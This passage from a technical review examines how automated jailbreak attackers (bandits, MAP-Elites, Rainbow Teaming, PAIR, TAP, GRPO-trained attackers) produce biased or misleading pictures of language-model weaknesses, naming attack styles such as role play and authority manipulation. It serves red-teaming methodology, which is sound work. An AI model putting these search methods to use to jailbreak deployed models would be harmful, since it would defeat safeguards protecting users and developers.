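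Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the learner's running estimates instead of the true success rates. Their method applies to algorithms that choose at random with probabilities based on those estimates. In their reference algorithm, the probability of choosing arm a is

q(a) = v( (m(a) − κ) / σ(a) )

where m(a) is the learner's current estimate for the arm and σ(a) is its uncertainty. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

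An observer who knows q(a) can recover m(a) − κ by applying the inverse of v and multiplying by σ(a). Subtracting the result for one arm from the result for another removes κ and leaves the difference between the learner's two estimates. The observer can compute σ(a) from the number of attempts, given the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards.

This works well only while the learner is still undecided. With the normal distribution as v, misjudging a probability of 50% as 51% changes the inverse by 0.025, while misjudging 0.1% as 1.1% changes it by 0.80, about 32 times as much. As an attacker settles on one style, the probabilities of the others approach zero, and very different gaps produce almost the same behavior.

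Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only rounds in which the learner chose an arm other than its most-used one and both arms had at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds. In their simulations, the share of usable rounds approached zero as the algorithms converged.

The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and can learn very little about them from a single choice. One solution is to make the learner keep its probabilities fixed for a batch of rounds, so that the observer can count how often it picks each arm. In an experiment with four arms and 20,000 rounds, the smallest batches had 500 rounds. At that size, the paper's formula guarantees only that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Larger batches give better estimates, but the learner then updates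 less often.

Even a perfect recovery of the learner's estimates could give a false picture of the target, because the estimates themselves may be wrong. In the invented log, for example, the attacker's early estimate of zero for misspelling was wrong.

The method also doesn't apply directly to the two selection rules Red-Bandit uses. UCB doesn't choose at random, and epsilon-greedy chooses at random with probabilities that depend only on which style currently ranks highest.

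### Inverting Red-Bandit's frequencies for GPT-3.5-turbo

Ziakas and colleagues report how often Red-Bandit used each style but not how often each style succeeded, so an inversion could add something here. If all styles had equal UCB scores at the end of the run, each style's gap in observed success rate follows from the number of attempts:

gap(a) = √( 2 ln T / n(a) ) − √( 2 ln T / n(best) )

With T = 1,040, the UCB frequencies for GPT-3.5-turbo give these results:

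| Style | Share of attempts | Implied attempts | Uncertainty bonus | Gap behind historical scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scenarios | 34.7% | 361 | 0.20 | – |
| Role play | 14.0% | 146 | 0.31 | 11 points |
| Uncommon dialects | 10.3% | 107 | 0.36 | 16 points |
| Hypotheticals | 8.7% | 90 | 0.39 | 20 points |
| Word play | 8.5% | 88 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| Authority manipulation | 6.0% | 62 | 0.47 | 28 points |
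| Technical terms, emotional manipulation | 4.6% each | 48 each | 0.54 | 34 points |
| Slang, misspellings | 4.3% each | 45 each | 0.56 | 36 points |

The attacker used historical scenarios eight times as often as slang, but slang's success rate need not be close to one eighth as high. If historical scenarios succeeded 60% of the time, slang would have succeeded 24% of the time.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that the frequencies come from a single run of 1,040 attempts, which the paper doesn't confirm. With only 400 attempts, the gap for dialects would be 25 points instead of 16. Another is that the bandit kept its estimates from one request to the next. It probably did, because a bandit that restarted for each request and used all ten attempts would try every style exactly once. A third is that each style's success rate stayed constant during the run.

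Treating the final scores as equal is a reasonable approximation, because UCB always picks the arm with the highest score and, at these counts, one more attempt usually moves a score by no more than a point or two. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, prove that for two arms the shares of attempts converge to values that satisfy the same equation. But convergence is very slow. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to √( ln ln T / ln T ), which falls only from 0.53 at 1,040 attempts to 0.44 at a million.

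Even if every assumption holds, the result is a gap between observed success rates, judged by the small Llama Guard model. With 361 and 107 attempts, sampling error alone is about 11 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be from 5 to 27 points. The run is also far too short to meet Guo and colleagues' condition.

By contrast, the epsilon-greedy attacker's frequencies imply that dialects had the highest observed success rate for about 78% of the run, and historical scenarios for only about 5%. If the underlying success rates were the same in both runs, at least one of the two rankings is wrong.

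The UCB ranking is probably somewhat better evidence for this pair of styles. In a run of 1,040 attempts, epsilon-greedy would have tried historical scenarios only about 59 times, and a bad start could have kept them out of the lead for a long time. But the evidence for either ranking is weak, and a list of successes for each style would have been more useful than any attempt to infer success rates from the pull counts.

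### Bias in the success rates

Once the log includes verdicts, dividing a style's successes by its attempts gives an estimate of its success rate, but this estimate is too low on average when the attacker chooses styles adaptively. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that every arm's estimate has this bias under epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB if the number of attempts is fixed in advance.

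This happens because the attacker tries a style more often after lucky early successes than after unlucky early failures. The extra attempts bring a lucky style's success rate back down toward its true value, while an unlucky style's rate tends to stay too low.

Nie and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. An attacker tries two styles once each and gives its third attempt to the one that did better, or to style 1 if they tie. The biases are:

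bias(1) = −½ μ(1) (1 − μ(1)) μ(2)

bias(2) = −½ μ(2) (1 − μ(2)) (1 − μ(1))

If both styles have a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate averages 43.75% for each, which is 6.25 percentage points too low. When both true rates are close to 100%, style 1 has the larger bias, even if it is the better style.

Over long runs, the bias mostly disappears under epsilon-greedy, because its random picks keep sampling arms whose early rewards were low by chance. The bias persists under a purely greedy algorithm. In a simulation with five arms, where each reward had a standard deviation of 1, its estimates were still too low by 0.21 after 1,000 rounds.

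It would be a mistake to conclude that success rates from an attack log are always cautious. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that two other common practices push estimates up. One is stopping when the results look good, and the other is picking out the best-looking arm afterwards. For any one arm chosen in advance, they give an exact formula:

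bias(a) = − Cov( μ̂(a), n(a) ) / E[ n(a) ]

Here μ̂(a) is the arm's observed success rate. If high observed rates go together with many attempts, as when a bandit algorithm keeps pulling an arm that succeeded early by luck, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if high observed rates go together with few attempts, as when a tester stops at the first success.

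Stopping at the first success is standard in jailbreak testing, and it can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a style works 10% of the time and a tester retries a request until it succeeds. Success on the first try gives a rate of 100%, success on the second gives 50%, and so on. By Shin and colleagues' calculation, these rates average about 26%.

Pooling all the attempts removes this bias if every request is equally hard, since 100 successes would take about 1,000 attempts. If some requests are harder than others, pooling gives the hard ones more weight because they take more attempts. For example, if half the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate across requests is 55%, but the pooled rate is only 18%.

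The winner's measured success rate also tends to be higher than its true rate. Suppose ten styles all work 30% of the time and a tester tries each ten times. On average, the style that scores best will have a measured success rate of about 53%.

When an attack combines adaptive choice, early stopping and selection of a winner, the net bias can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues determined the direction for one algorithm, a variant of UCB that searches for the best arm and stops when one arm clearly stands out. The observed success rate of the arm it reports is always higher, on average, than the true rate.

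### When two styles work equally well

Kalvit and Zeevi prove that if two styles have the same success rate, UCB uses them about equally often in the long run. It also splits its attempts almost evenly between them if the gap in their success rates is small compared with √(ln T / T), which is about 8 percentage points for a run of T = 1,040 attempts.

Thompson sampling, which picks the arm with the highest randomly drawn score, can split attempts very unevenly between two equally good arms. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that if both arms always succeed, the share of attempts that goes to either one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. So in one run out of five, one of two identical styles would get at least 90% of the attempts. If neither arm ever succeeds, the split approaches 50:50.

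The proof covers only these two extremes, but the simulations suggest that uneven splits appear quickly once the success rate rises above zero. A Thompson sampling attacker could therefore seem to find a specific weakness in a model that is equally vulnerable to every attack it tries.

Having the verdicts doesn't fully solve this problem. In another simulation with two equal arms, Kalvit and Zeevi calculated the standard test statistic for a difference between them. Under UCB, the statistic followed the normal distribution that the test assumes, but under Thompson sampling it clearly didn't. A standard significance test on a log from Thompson sampling could therefore find a difference between two equally effective styles more often than its stated error rate allows.

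### Weighting and reserved random attempts

One correction is to weight each verdict by how unlikely the choice was. If p_t(a) is the probability that the attacker would choose style a at attempt t, and r_t is the verdict, the inverse-propensity estimate is

μ̂(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t / p_t(a)

where the sum covers the attempts that used style a. A success with a style that had a 1% chance of being picked counts as 100 successes, to stand in for the occasions when the attacker picked something else. If the recorded probabilities are right and never zero, the estimate is unbiased.

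The weighted estimate can also be very noisy. With ten styles and ε = 0.1, the attacker picks each style that isn't in the lead with a probability of 1%. In a run of 1,040 attempts, a single success with such a style would raise its estimate by almost 10 percentage points. In Nie and colleagues' simulations of epsilon-greedy, weighting removed the bias but made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

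*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) develops a more stable version. The method starts from a prediction of each arm's reward and uses the weighted verdicts only to correct that prediction, which is called augmented weighting. It then adjusts how much each attempt counts, so that a few rare choices don't dominate the variance. The resulting test statistic is approximately normal in large samples, which makes ordinary confidence intervals valid again. In the paper's simulations, the method compared well with existing alternatives on both accuracy and interval width.

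None of these weighting methods work on a log from plain UCB. They divide by the probability of picking a style, and given the results so far, UCB picks one style with certainty and every other style with probability zero.

Nie and colleagues tested two other corrections, both of which must be set up before the attack starts. In the simpler one, the attacker makes two attempts each time the bandit picks a style, uses one verdict to guide later choices, and saves the other for estimation. The saved verdicts are unbiased, but they make up only half the data. In the other, the attacker adds random noise to the selection rule, then estimates success rates with a method that accounts for how the algorithm made its choices. In short runs with two or five arms, this second correction left between 2% and 18% of the original bias.

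For red teaming, the most practical remedy is probably to reserve a share of attempts for random testing, in which the tester picks both the style and the request at random, regardless of earlier results. If the tester fixes the number of reserved attempts in advance, the average verdict for a style over those attempts is unbiased. The bandit can still learn from them without biasing this average, because its estimates don't affect which styles are picked.

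If a tester reserved 20% of a 1,040-attempt run for styles chosen at random, each of ten styles would get about 21 of those attempts. For a style that works half the time, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If the tester also chose at random which attempts to reserve, each attempt would have an 82% chance of using UCB's preferred style and a 2% chance of using each other style. If the tester recorded those probabilities, weighted estimates could use the rest of the log as well, and no verdict would count more than 50 times.

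An epsilon-greedy attacker already makes random attempts of this kind. With ε = 0.1, about 104 of 1,040 attempts would be random, or roughly ten for each style. To use them, the tester only has to record which picks were random, including those that landed on the leading style.

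## Maps and trajectories produced by search attackers

Search attackers write new prompts by altering earlier ones, whereas a bandit attacker picks from existing styles or combinations. Some search attackers keep the best prompt for each type of attack, and researchers present the resulting grid as a map of the target's weaknesses. Others pursue one harmful request at a time and leave a trajectory, a series of prompts that ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

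### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Most of the maps come from the MAP-Elites algorithm. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it using robot design. MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight, whereas an ordinary search would look only for the fastest robot overall. The user chooses the features and divides each into intervals, which produces a grid with one cell per combination of intervals.

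For attack prompts, the features might be topic and attack style, and the score measures how harmful the target's reply is. The program scores some starting prompts, places each in its cell, and then repeats four steps:

1. Select a filled cell at random and take its prompt as the parent.
2. Mutate the parent, for example by rewording it or changing its style.
3. Send the new prompt to the target, score the reply, and work out which cell the prompt belongs in.
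4. Keep the new prompt if that cell is empty or if it outscores the prompt already there. Otherwise discard it.

The finished grid is the archive, and coloring each cell by its score turns it into a map.

Mouret and Clune write that a cell might stay empty because nothing with those features exists or because the search failed to produce it. Neither reason implies that the target is safe there. They also note that a user who can move through the features directly can search them exhaustively and doesn't need MAP-Elites.

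*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used MAP-Elites in a case close to that one. The attacks combined six strategies with six encodings, for only 36 combinations, and prompt length formed a third axis. A run of 30 generations with 30 prompts each makes 900 prompts, enough to test every combination 25 times. Testing them evenly would have produced a success rate for each combination, measured the same way for every target.

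### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of search to jailbreaking. Its grid has ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Unlike basic MAP-Elites, the program chooses the destination cell before it mutates a prompt. A language model then rewrites the parent prompt to fit the cell's risk category and attack style, and a judge model compares the target's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

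The program favors destination cells where the current prompt scores poorly, to avoid spending attempts on cells where attacks have already succeeded. It therefore sends more attempts to the cells that the target resists best. Anyone who interpreted its choice frequencies the way Ziakas and colleagues interpret Red-Bandit's would mistake the target's strengths for its weaknesses.

The finished archives have similar success rates across targets. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried each archive on other models, the differences were much larger. Prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time, while those found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time. An archive's content clearly depends on the target, but two models can both have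 nearly full grids even when one required much stronger attacks than the other.

A full grid may also exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses. Attack categories overlap, so slight variations of one effective prompt can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues discard any new prompt that is too similar to its parent. When they removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and a measure of text overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

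### PAIR and tree search

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which works on a single harmful request. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model sees the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and tries again. The standard version runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each and stops once it succeeds.

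A PAIR trajectory depends heavily on where it starts. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. Against Vicuna, 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks came from the role-play instructions. That could mean Vicuna is vulnerable to role play, or that the role-play instructions were the best written. Successes were most likely on the first or second attempt, which left little time for refinement to correct for the starting point.

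*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR by following several lines of attack at once. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model deletes the off-topic ones, the target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring prompts continue to the next round. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no deletions.

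The evaluator partly determines the shape of the tree. When it deletes an off-topic prompt, the target never receives that prompt, so the missing branch is not evidence about the target. Other branches end because of the score on a single reply. Small changes to the procedure also greatly affect the results. Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but only 48% without branching. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55 queries per request instead of 23.

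A trajectory is good evidence of how a particular failure came about, and a developer can replay it. To turn many trajectories into a map, someone has to sort the prompts into cells afterward.

### Five maps of GPT-OSS-20B

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026) maps prompts on a 25-by-25 grid, which makes it possible to compare maps of one target from different search methods. One axis is indirection, from a plain request to a metaphorical one, and the other is authority framing, from none to an administrator's persona. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes.

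The score, called Alignment Deviation, also runs from 0 to 1. Two judge models rate the reply on ten categories of harm, and the score comes from the highest-rated category. A cell counts as vulnerable if its score exceeds 0.5.

Munshi and colleagues gave each method 15,000 queries per target. They compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, TAP, random prompts and a gradient search, which optimizes a string of characters added to the prompt. These are the results for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, with coverage converted into cells:

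| Method | Cells filled, of 625 | Vulnerable cells | Vulnerable share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| Random prompts | 5 | 3 | 60.0% |
| TAP | 160 | 68 | 42.5% |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 18.5% |
| Gradient search | 217 | 0 | 0% |

A tester with only the MAP-Elites map would conclude that the model fails in most of the places the search reached. The PAIR map would suggest that the model is fairly robust, and the gradient map would show no weakness at all.

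Munshi and colleagues take the high share under MAP-Elites as a sign that it finds the most informative regions. A simpler explanation is that MAP-Elites is designed to raise the score of every cell it fills, whereas PAIR is designed only to fulfil a request.

The MAP-Elites and PAIR maps may not contradict each other. Together they fill 622 cells, fewer than the grid contains, so they could have no cell in common. They probably overlap a good deal, but only a cell-by-cell comparison could show whether their results conflict for the same kinds of prompt.

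MAP-Elites left 398 cells of GPT-OSS-20B's grid empty, and PAIR filled at least 168 of them. Many of the gaps are therefore due to the search method rather than the model, although Munshi and colleagues suggest that large parts of the grid resist their mutations.

### What the maps agree on

The comparison between targets is more reliable than any one map, because Llama-3-8B was the easiest of the three models to break under all four methods. Its vulnerable share was 94% under MAP-Elites, 98% under TAP, 91% under random prompts and 76% under PAIR. Each figure is higher than the same method's figure for GPT-OSS-20B, and none of the methods found a vulnerable cell on GPT-5-Mini.

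The gradient search can't be included in this comparison because its figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent. Its row lists 7.20% coverage, which is 45 cells, but 173 vulnerable cells. Vulnerable cells are a subset of filled cells, so one of the numbers must be wrong or must count something else, perhaps prompts.

Munshi and colleagues argue that failures form "behavioral attraction basins", extended regions where different prompts lead to similar harmful replies, and that each model has its own topology. They describe Llama-3-8B as having one large plateau of vulnerability, GPT-OSS-20B as having scattered basins, and GPT-5-Mini as uniformly robust. They propose using maps of these regions to target repairs and check new versions of a model.

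Such a map could show a developer whether failures cluster around claims of authority, which a single success rate can't. *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents that use tools, also presents its archive as a way to map the "vulnerability landscape". But a map can guide repairs only if the target determines its shape.

### What coverage measures

The coordinates in *Manifold of Failure* describe prompts, so a prompt that claims administrator status belongs in the same row whether the target obeys it or refuses. In basic MAP-Elites, the target's replies affect coverage only indirectly, by determining which prompts survive to become parents. They would affect it more directly if the program required a minimum score before filling an empty cell.

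Random prompts are a useful check on coverage because they aren't derived from earlier prompts and the target's replies can't influence them. They should therefore fill about the same number of cells for every target, but they filled 33 on Llama-3-8B, 31 on GPT-5-Mini and only 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. Either the runs used quite different prompts, or the program left out prompts whose replies scored close to zero. In either case, it is risky to treat coverage as a property of the model.

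The mutation settings matter more directly because they push the search outward across the grid. Half of all mutations shift a prompt along one of the two axes, and the other half is split evenly among five operations, such as paraphrasing and combining two parents. The 100 starting prompts determine where on the grid the search begins.

Mitra's results suggest the same thing. The search filled 36 of 216 cells on each of the four targets, including a small coding model without dedicated safety training that complied under every strategy. Mitra nevertheless reports "distinct vulnerability profiles" for the four. Coverage was the same for a model that always complied and one that never did, so any real differences must lie in the scores.

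The QD-score, a standard summary that adds up the scores of all filled cells, mixes coverage with vulnerability. GPT-5-Mini has a QD-score of 213.2 and no vulnerable cells, while GPT-OSS-20B has a QD-score of 165.8 and 146 vulnerable cells. GPT-5-Mini's score is higher because the search filled twice as many cells for that model, although the text of *Manifold of Failure* describes GPT-5-Mini's score as the lowest of the three.

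The tester also chooses the axes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports coverage for a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and acknowledges that other taxonomies are possible. A failure that depends on some other feature, such as the language of the prompt, would appear on such a map only as unexplained variation.

### Bands that may come from the coordinate scorer

All three maps that MAP-Elites produced have narrow horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly. In the Llama-3-8B map, the bands have low scores and lie at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues infer that models have discrete thresholds for recognizing authority.

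The language model that assigned the coordinates could have produced these bands. Suppose it tended to give coordinates in steps of 0.05, as language models often do when giving ratings. Each row of the grid is 0.04 wide, so no multiple of 0.05 would fall in the rows from 0.16 to 0.20, 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. Three of those four rows lie close to the reported corridors. If the plotting software treated nearly empty rows as having low scores, those rows would look safe.

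A scorer that used only those steps on both axes could fill at most 441 cells. The fullest map has 452 filled cells, so the scorer must have given finer values at least occasionally. A histogram of the raw coordinates would show how often.

### One high score per cell

MAP-Elites keeps the highest score recorded in each cell, usually based on a single reply. Munshi and colleagues ran their targets at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A prompt that scores well once by luck therefore stays in its cell until another prompt beats that score.

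Researchers who use MAP-Elites in robotics know this problem well. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, warn that when scores are noisy, solutions that scored well by luck can make up most of the final collection. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a case in which archived solutions scored lower when replayed than they had originally.

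Luck can also create a pattern where none exists. The MAP-Elites run on GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 66 prompts per filled cell. If a target were equally weak everywhere, so that any prompt had a 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, a cell that received 66 prompts would have a 74% chance of being marked vulnerable, while one that received 20 would have a 33% chance. The map would have red and green regions that reflected where the search had tried more prompts.

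*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, and one variant reports the prompt with the median score instead of the best. The result for a cell then depends less on one lucky reply, although prompts must still pass a minimum score to enter the archive.

The maximum also obscures which harmful request each cell contains. *Manifold of Failure* uses only indirection and authority as axes, and its score takes the worst of ten harm categories. MAP-Elites can therefore fill every cell with whichever request the target model resists least. A row of red cells at high authority could mean that claims of authority make the model more likely to comply, or that a request it would have granted anyway ended up there. Samvelyan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making the risk category an axis.

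### Why neighboring cells look alike

The argument for basins depends on vulnerable cells forming connected regions, which MAP-Elites tends to produce by itself. If a mutation moves a successful prompt slightly along the authority axis, the offspring lands in or near the next cell and keeps most of the same text. Two adjacent vulnerable cells may therefore hold variants of one prompt, much like the near-duplicates that filled Samvelyan and colleagues' archive without the similarity filter.

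Tracing each prompt's ancestry would help separate the explanations. If unrelated prompts in a region produce the same failure, that would be good evidence of a basin. A region filled by one family of prompts would show that the target has at least one weakness, which persists under small changes in wording.

### The ceiling at 0.50

MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all reached a peak score of exactly 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues see this as a hard limit that the model's safety training imposes. The cells that MAP-Elites filled averaged 0.472, so more than 70% of them must have scored between 0.40 and 0.50.

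Different searches would be unlikely to stop at 0.5 unless the scale contributed to that result. The gradient search on GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at 0.5, even though PAIR, TAP and MAP-Elites reached 1.00 on that model. A peak of 0.5 is therefore not specific to GPT-5-Mini.

The judges return a verdict, safe or unsafe, and a confidence score for each category. If the program counts a safe verdict as 0 and averages it with the confidence score, no reply judged safe can exceed 0.50. If the confidence refers to the verdict and not to the harm, a firm refusal would score close to 0.50. GPT-5-Mini may well have refused nearly everything, and if so, it would be fair to call it robust. But a score of 0.47 would then not mean moderate misbehavior, and small dips below it would have no clear meaning.

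Mitra's map of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is flat for a similar reason. The best score under every strategy was exactly 0.4, the fixed value for replies classed as ambiguous. Every prompt in that experiment contained the same placeholder request for something unspecified but harmful, so a model could easily reply without refusing or helping. Mitra points out that the search can't make progress when the scores are identical.

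In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested replacing the pairwise judge with a numerical harm score on a fixed scale. The search soon reached the maximum score of 1.0, and the archive almost stopped changing.

### Re-scoring and re-running

Flageat and Cully describe a check for lucky results that they call a corrected archive. The tester evaluates the solutions in each cell many times, then places each solution again according to the average or median of its new measurements. Earlier studies used 50 evaluations per cell, and Flageat and Cully used 512. For the MAP-Elites map of GPT-OSS-20B, 50 replies per cell would take 11,350 queries, fewer than the search itself took.

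Re-scoring would show which red cells reflect consistent failures and which reflect a single chance failure. Rating each prompt again with the coordinate scorer would show how many stay in their cells. Neither test can show that a green or empty cell is safe, because both reuse prompts that the search has already found.

To tell whether a map's shape comes from the target or from the search, the tester has to repeat the search several times on each target, using new starting prompts. If two maps of GPT-OSS-20B resemble each other much more than either resembles a map of Llama-3-8B, the shape probably comes from the target. If they don't, the differences between models could be due to variation between runs. Repeating the search with other mutation weights would show how much the search program contributes to the shape.

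The comparison has to account for how many cells in each map hold successful attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each search three times, and the overall success rate on Llama 2 varied by only about one percentage point. But two 100-cell maps with 92 successes each must agree on at least 84 cells, wherever the failures are.

Another of their experiments shows that re-scoring old prompts can give a very different result from re-running the search. They trained Llama 2 to refuse prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. Their success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39%.

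## What a trained attacker converges on

Most of the attackers described so far leave the model that writes the prompts unchanged and adapt only what they ask it for. Reinforcement learning updates that model to make attacks like its earlier successes more likely. After enough updates, the model writes some styles of attack constantly and others hardly ever. Treating that mix as a profile of the target's weaknesses assumes that repeated training runs against the same target would produce much the same mix.

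### One update on eight attacks

Several recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on one request, and the judge's verdict on each, 1 or 0, is again its reward r. Each attack then gets an advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

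Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks, six with role play and two with hypothetical framing, and one of each kind succeeds. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Style | Attacks | Successes | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 6 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −1.15 |
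| Hypothetical framing | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.15 |

The update favors hypothetical framing because it succeeded once in two tries. If both styles work equally often, that result was luck, but the reward doesn't restore the old balance. Later groups shift the mix at random in either direction from its new position, and a style that the attacker stops writing earns no advantage, so it can't easily come back. If hypothetical framing does work slightly better, its share grows faster the more often the attacker already writes it.

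Training also reinforces early successes more strongly, when successes are rare. In a group of 16 attacks, a lone success has an advantage of 3.87, while each success has an advantage of 1 if half the attacks work. When every attack succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so an attacker that has found one reliable method gets no signal to look for another.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum for ordinary reinforcement learning with such a penalty:

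p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp( R(x) / β )

Here p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing prompt x, R(x) is the prompt's average reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.005, a typical small value, a one-percentage-point advantage in success rate multiplies a prompt's frequency relative to another prompt by 7.4, and a five-point advantage multiplies it by about 22,000. If two prompts succeed equally often, the ratio of their frequencies stays the same as in the starting model. GRPO's division by σ changes the exact formula, but even an ideally trained attacker would exaggerate small gaps in success rate and retain the starting model's tendencies.

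### Three runs from the same starting point

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with GRPO and found that the attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of framings. Their best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 90% to 91% of requests to that model. Like the bandits' choices, its attacks transferred well, succeeding on 82% to 93% of requests to three models it had never trained against.

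*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied the collapse by running the training three times with different random seeds. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, with success as its only reward. After every two attacker updates, the target was trained to refuse attacks that had worked, which is known as co-training.

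Tava measures narrowing by attack diversity retention (ADR). A sentence encoder turns each attack into a vector, and d(b) is the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks on request b. Then

ADR = Σ d(b) after training / Σ d(b) before training

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a request are as spread out as before, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. The measurements used eight attacks on each of 26 requests kept out of training.

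| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Requests broken on the first try, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Share of successes at update 1: format transformation | 54% | 70% | 59% |
| Share of successes at update 1: hypothetical framing | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Share of successes at update 24: format transformation | 9% | 25% | 19% |
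| Share of successes at update 24: hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| Share of successes at update 24: all other styles | 12% | 12% | 49% |

The success rates measure attacks on the original target, while the style shares come from attacks on the target as it was at that update. Format transformation means asking for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list.

Hypothetical framing was the leading style at the end of all three runs, but the mix of styles varied with the seed. In Run 3, it finished only two points ahead of contextual manipulation, which builds a harmless-looking backstory around the request. A tester who had only Run 1 would therefore report one dominant weakness, rather than the several that Run 3 suggests. The lead was also unstable in Runs 2 and 3, where hypothetical framing didn't take it for good until updates 17 and 18, respectively. ADR doesn't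 show these differences because it is nearly the same in every run.

The three runs started from the same two models but ended with different mixes, so the end point isn't a property of the original Phi-4-mini alone. The mixes could still reflect the final targets, which differed because each had trained on its own attacker's successes. The runs' agreement on a leader is also hard to interpret, because they shared a starting attacker and a judge as well as a starting target.

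The early updates may explain part of the difference. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, re-examined the records of these runs. Over the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up 6.9%, 6.9% and 8.2% of attacks in the three runs but 18.4%, 14.5% and 10.5% of successes, so it succeeded at about 2.7, 2.1 and 1.3 times the average rate. The runs finished in the same order. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the order is what we would expect if training amplified early successes.

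By the end of training, hypothetical framing had lost almost all of its advantage over the attacker's other styles. Over the last three updates, it made up 62% of attacks and 65% of successes in Run 2, and 41% of attacks and 38% of successes in Run 3, where it worked slightly worse than the rest. Success rates for each style would have been fairly similar, even though the attacker used hypothetical framing most often.

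Some of the fall in ADR comes from longer attacks, which tend to lie closer together in the encoder's space. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons and partly because ADR was clearly below 0.75 in all three runs at update 22. ADR can rebound, as it did in Run 1 from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18, so the final values may make the evidence for narrowing look somewhat stronger than it is.

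### Training against a frozen target

Tava's follow-up compared co-training with two variations, one in which the target never changed and one in which the attacker learned at half the rate. Each ran once, from the same seed.

| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
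| Share of attacks using the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success rate with that opening, iterations 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Success rate with other openings, iterations 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |

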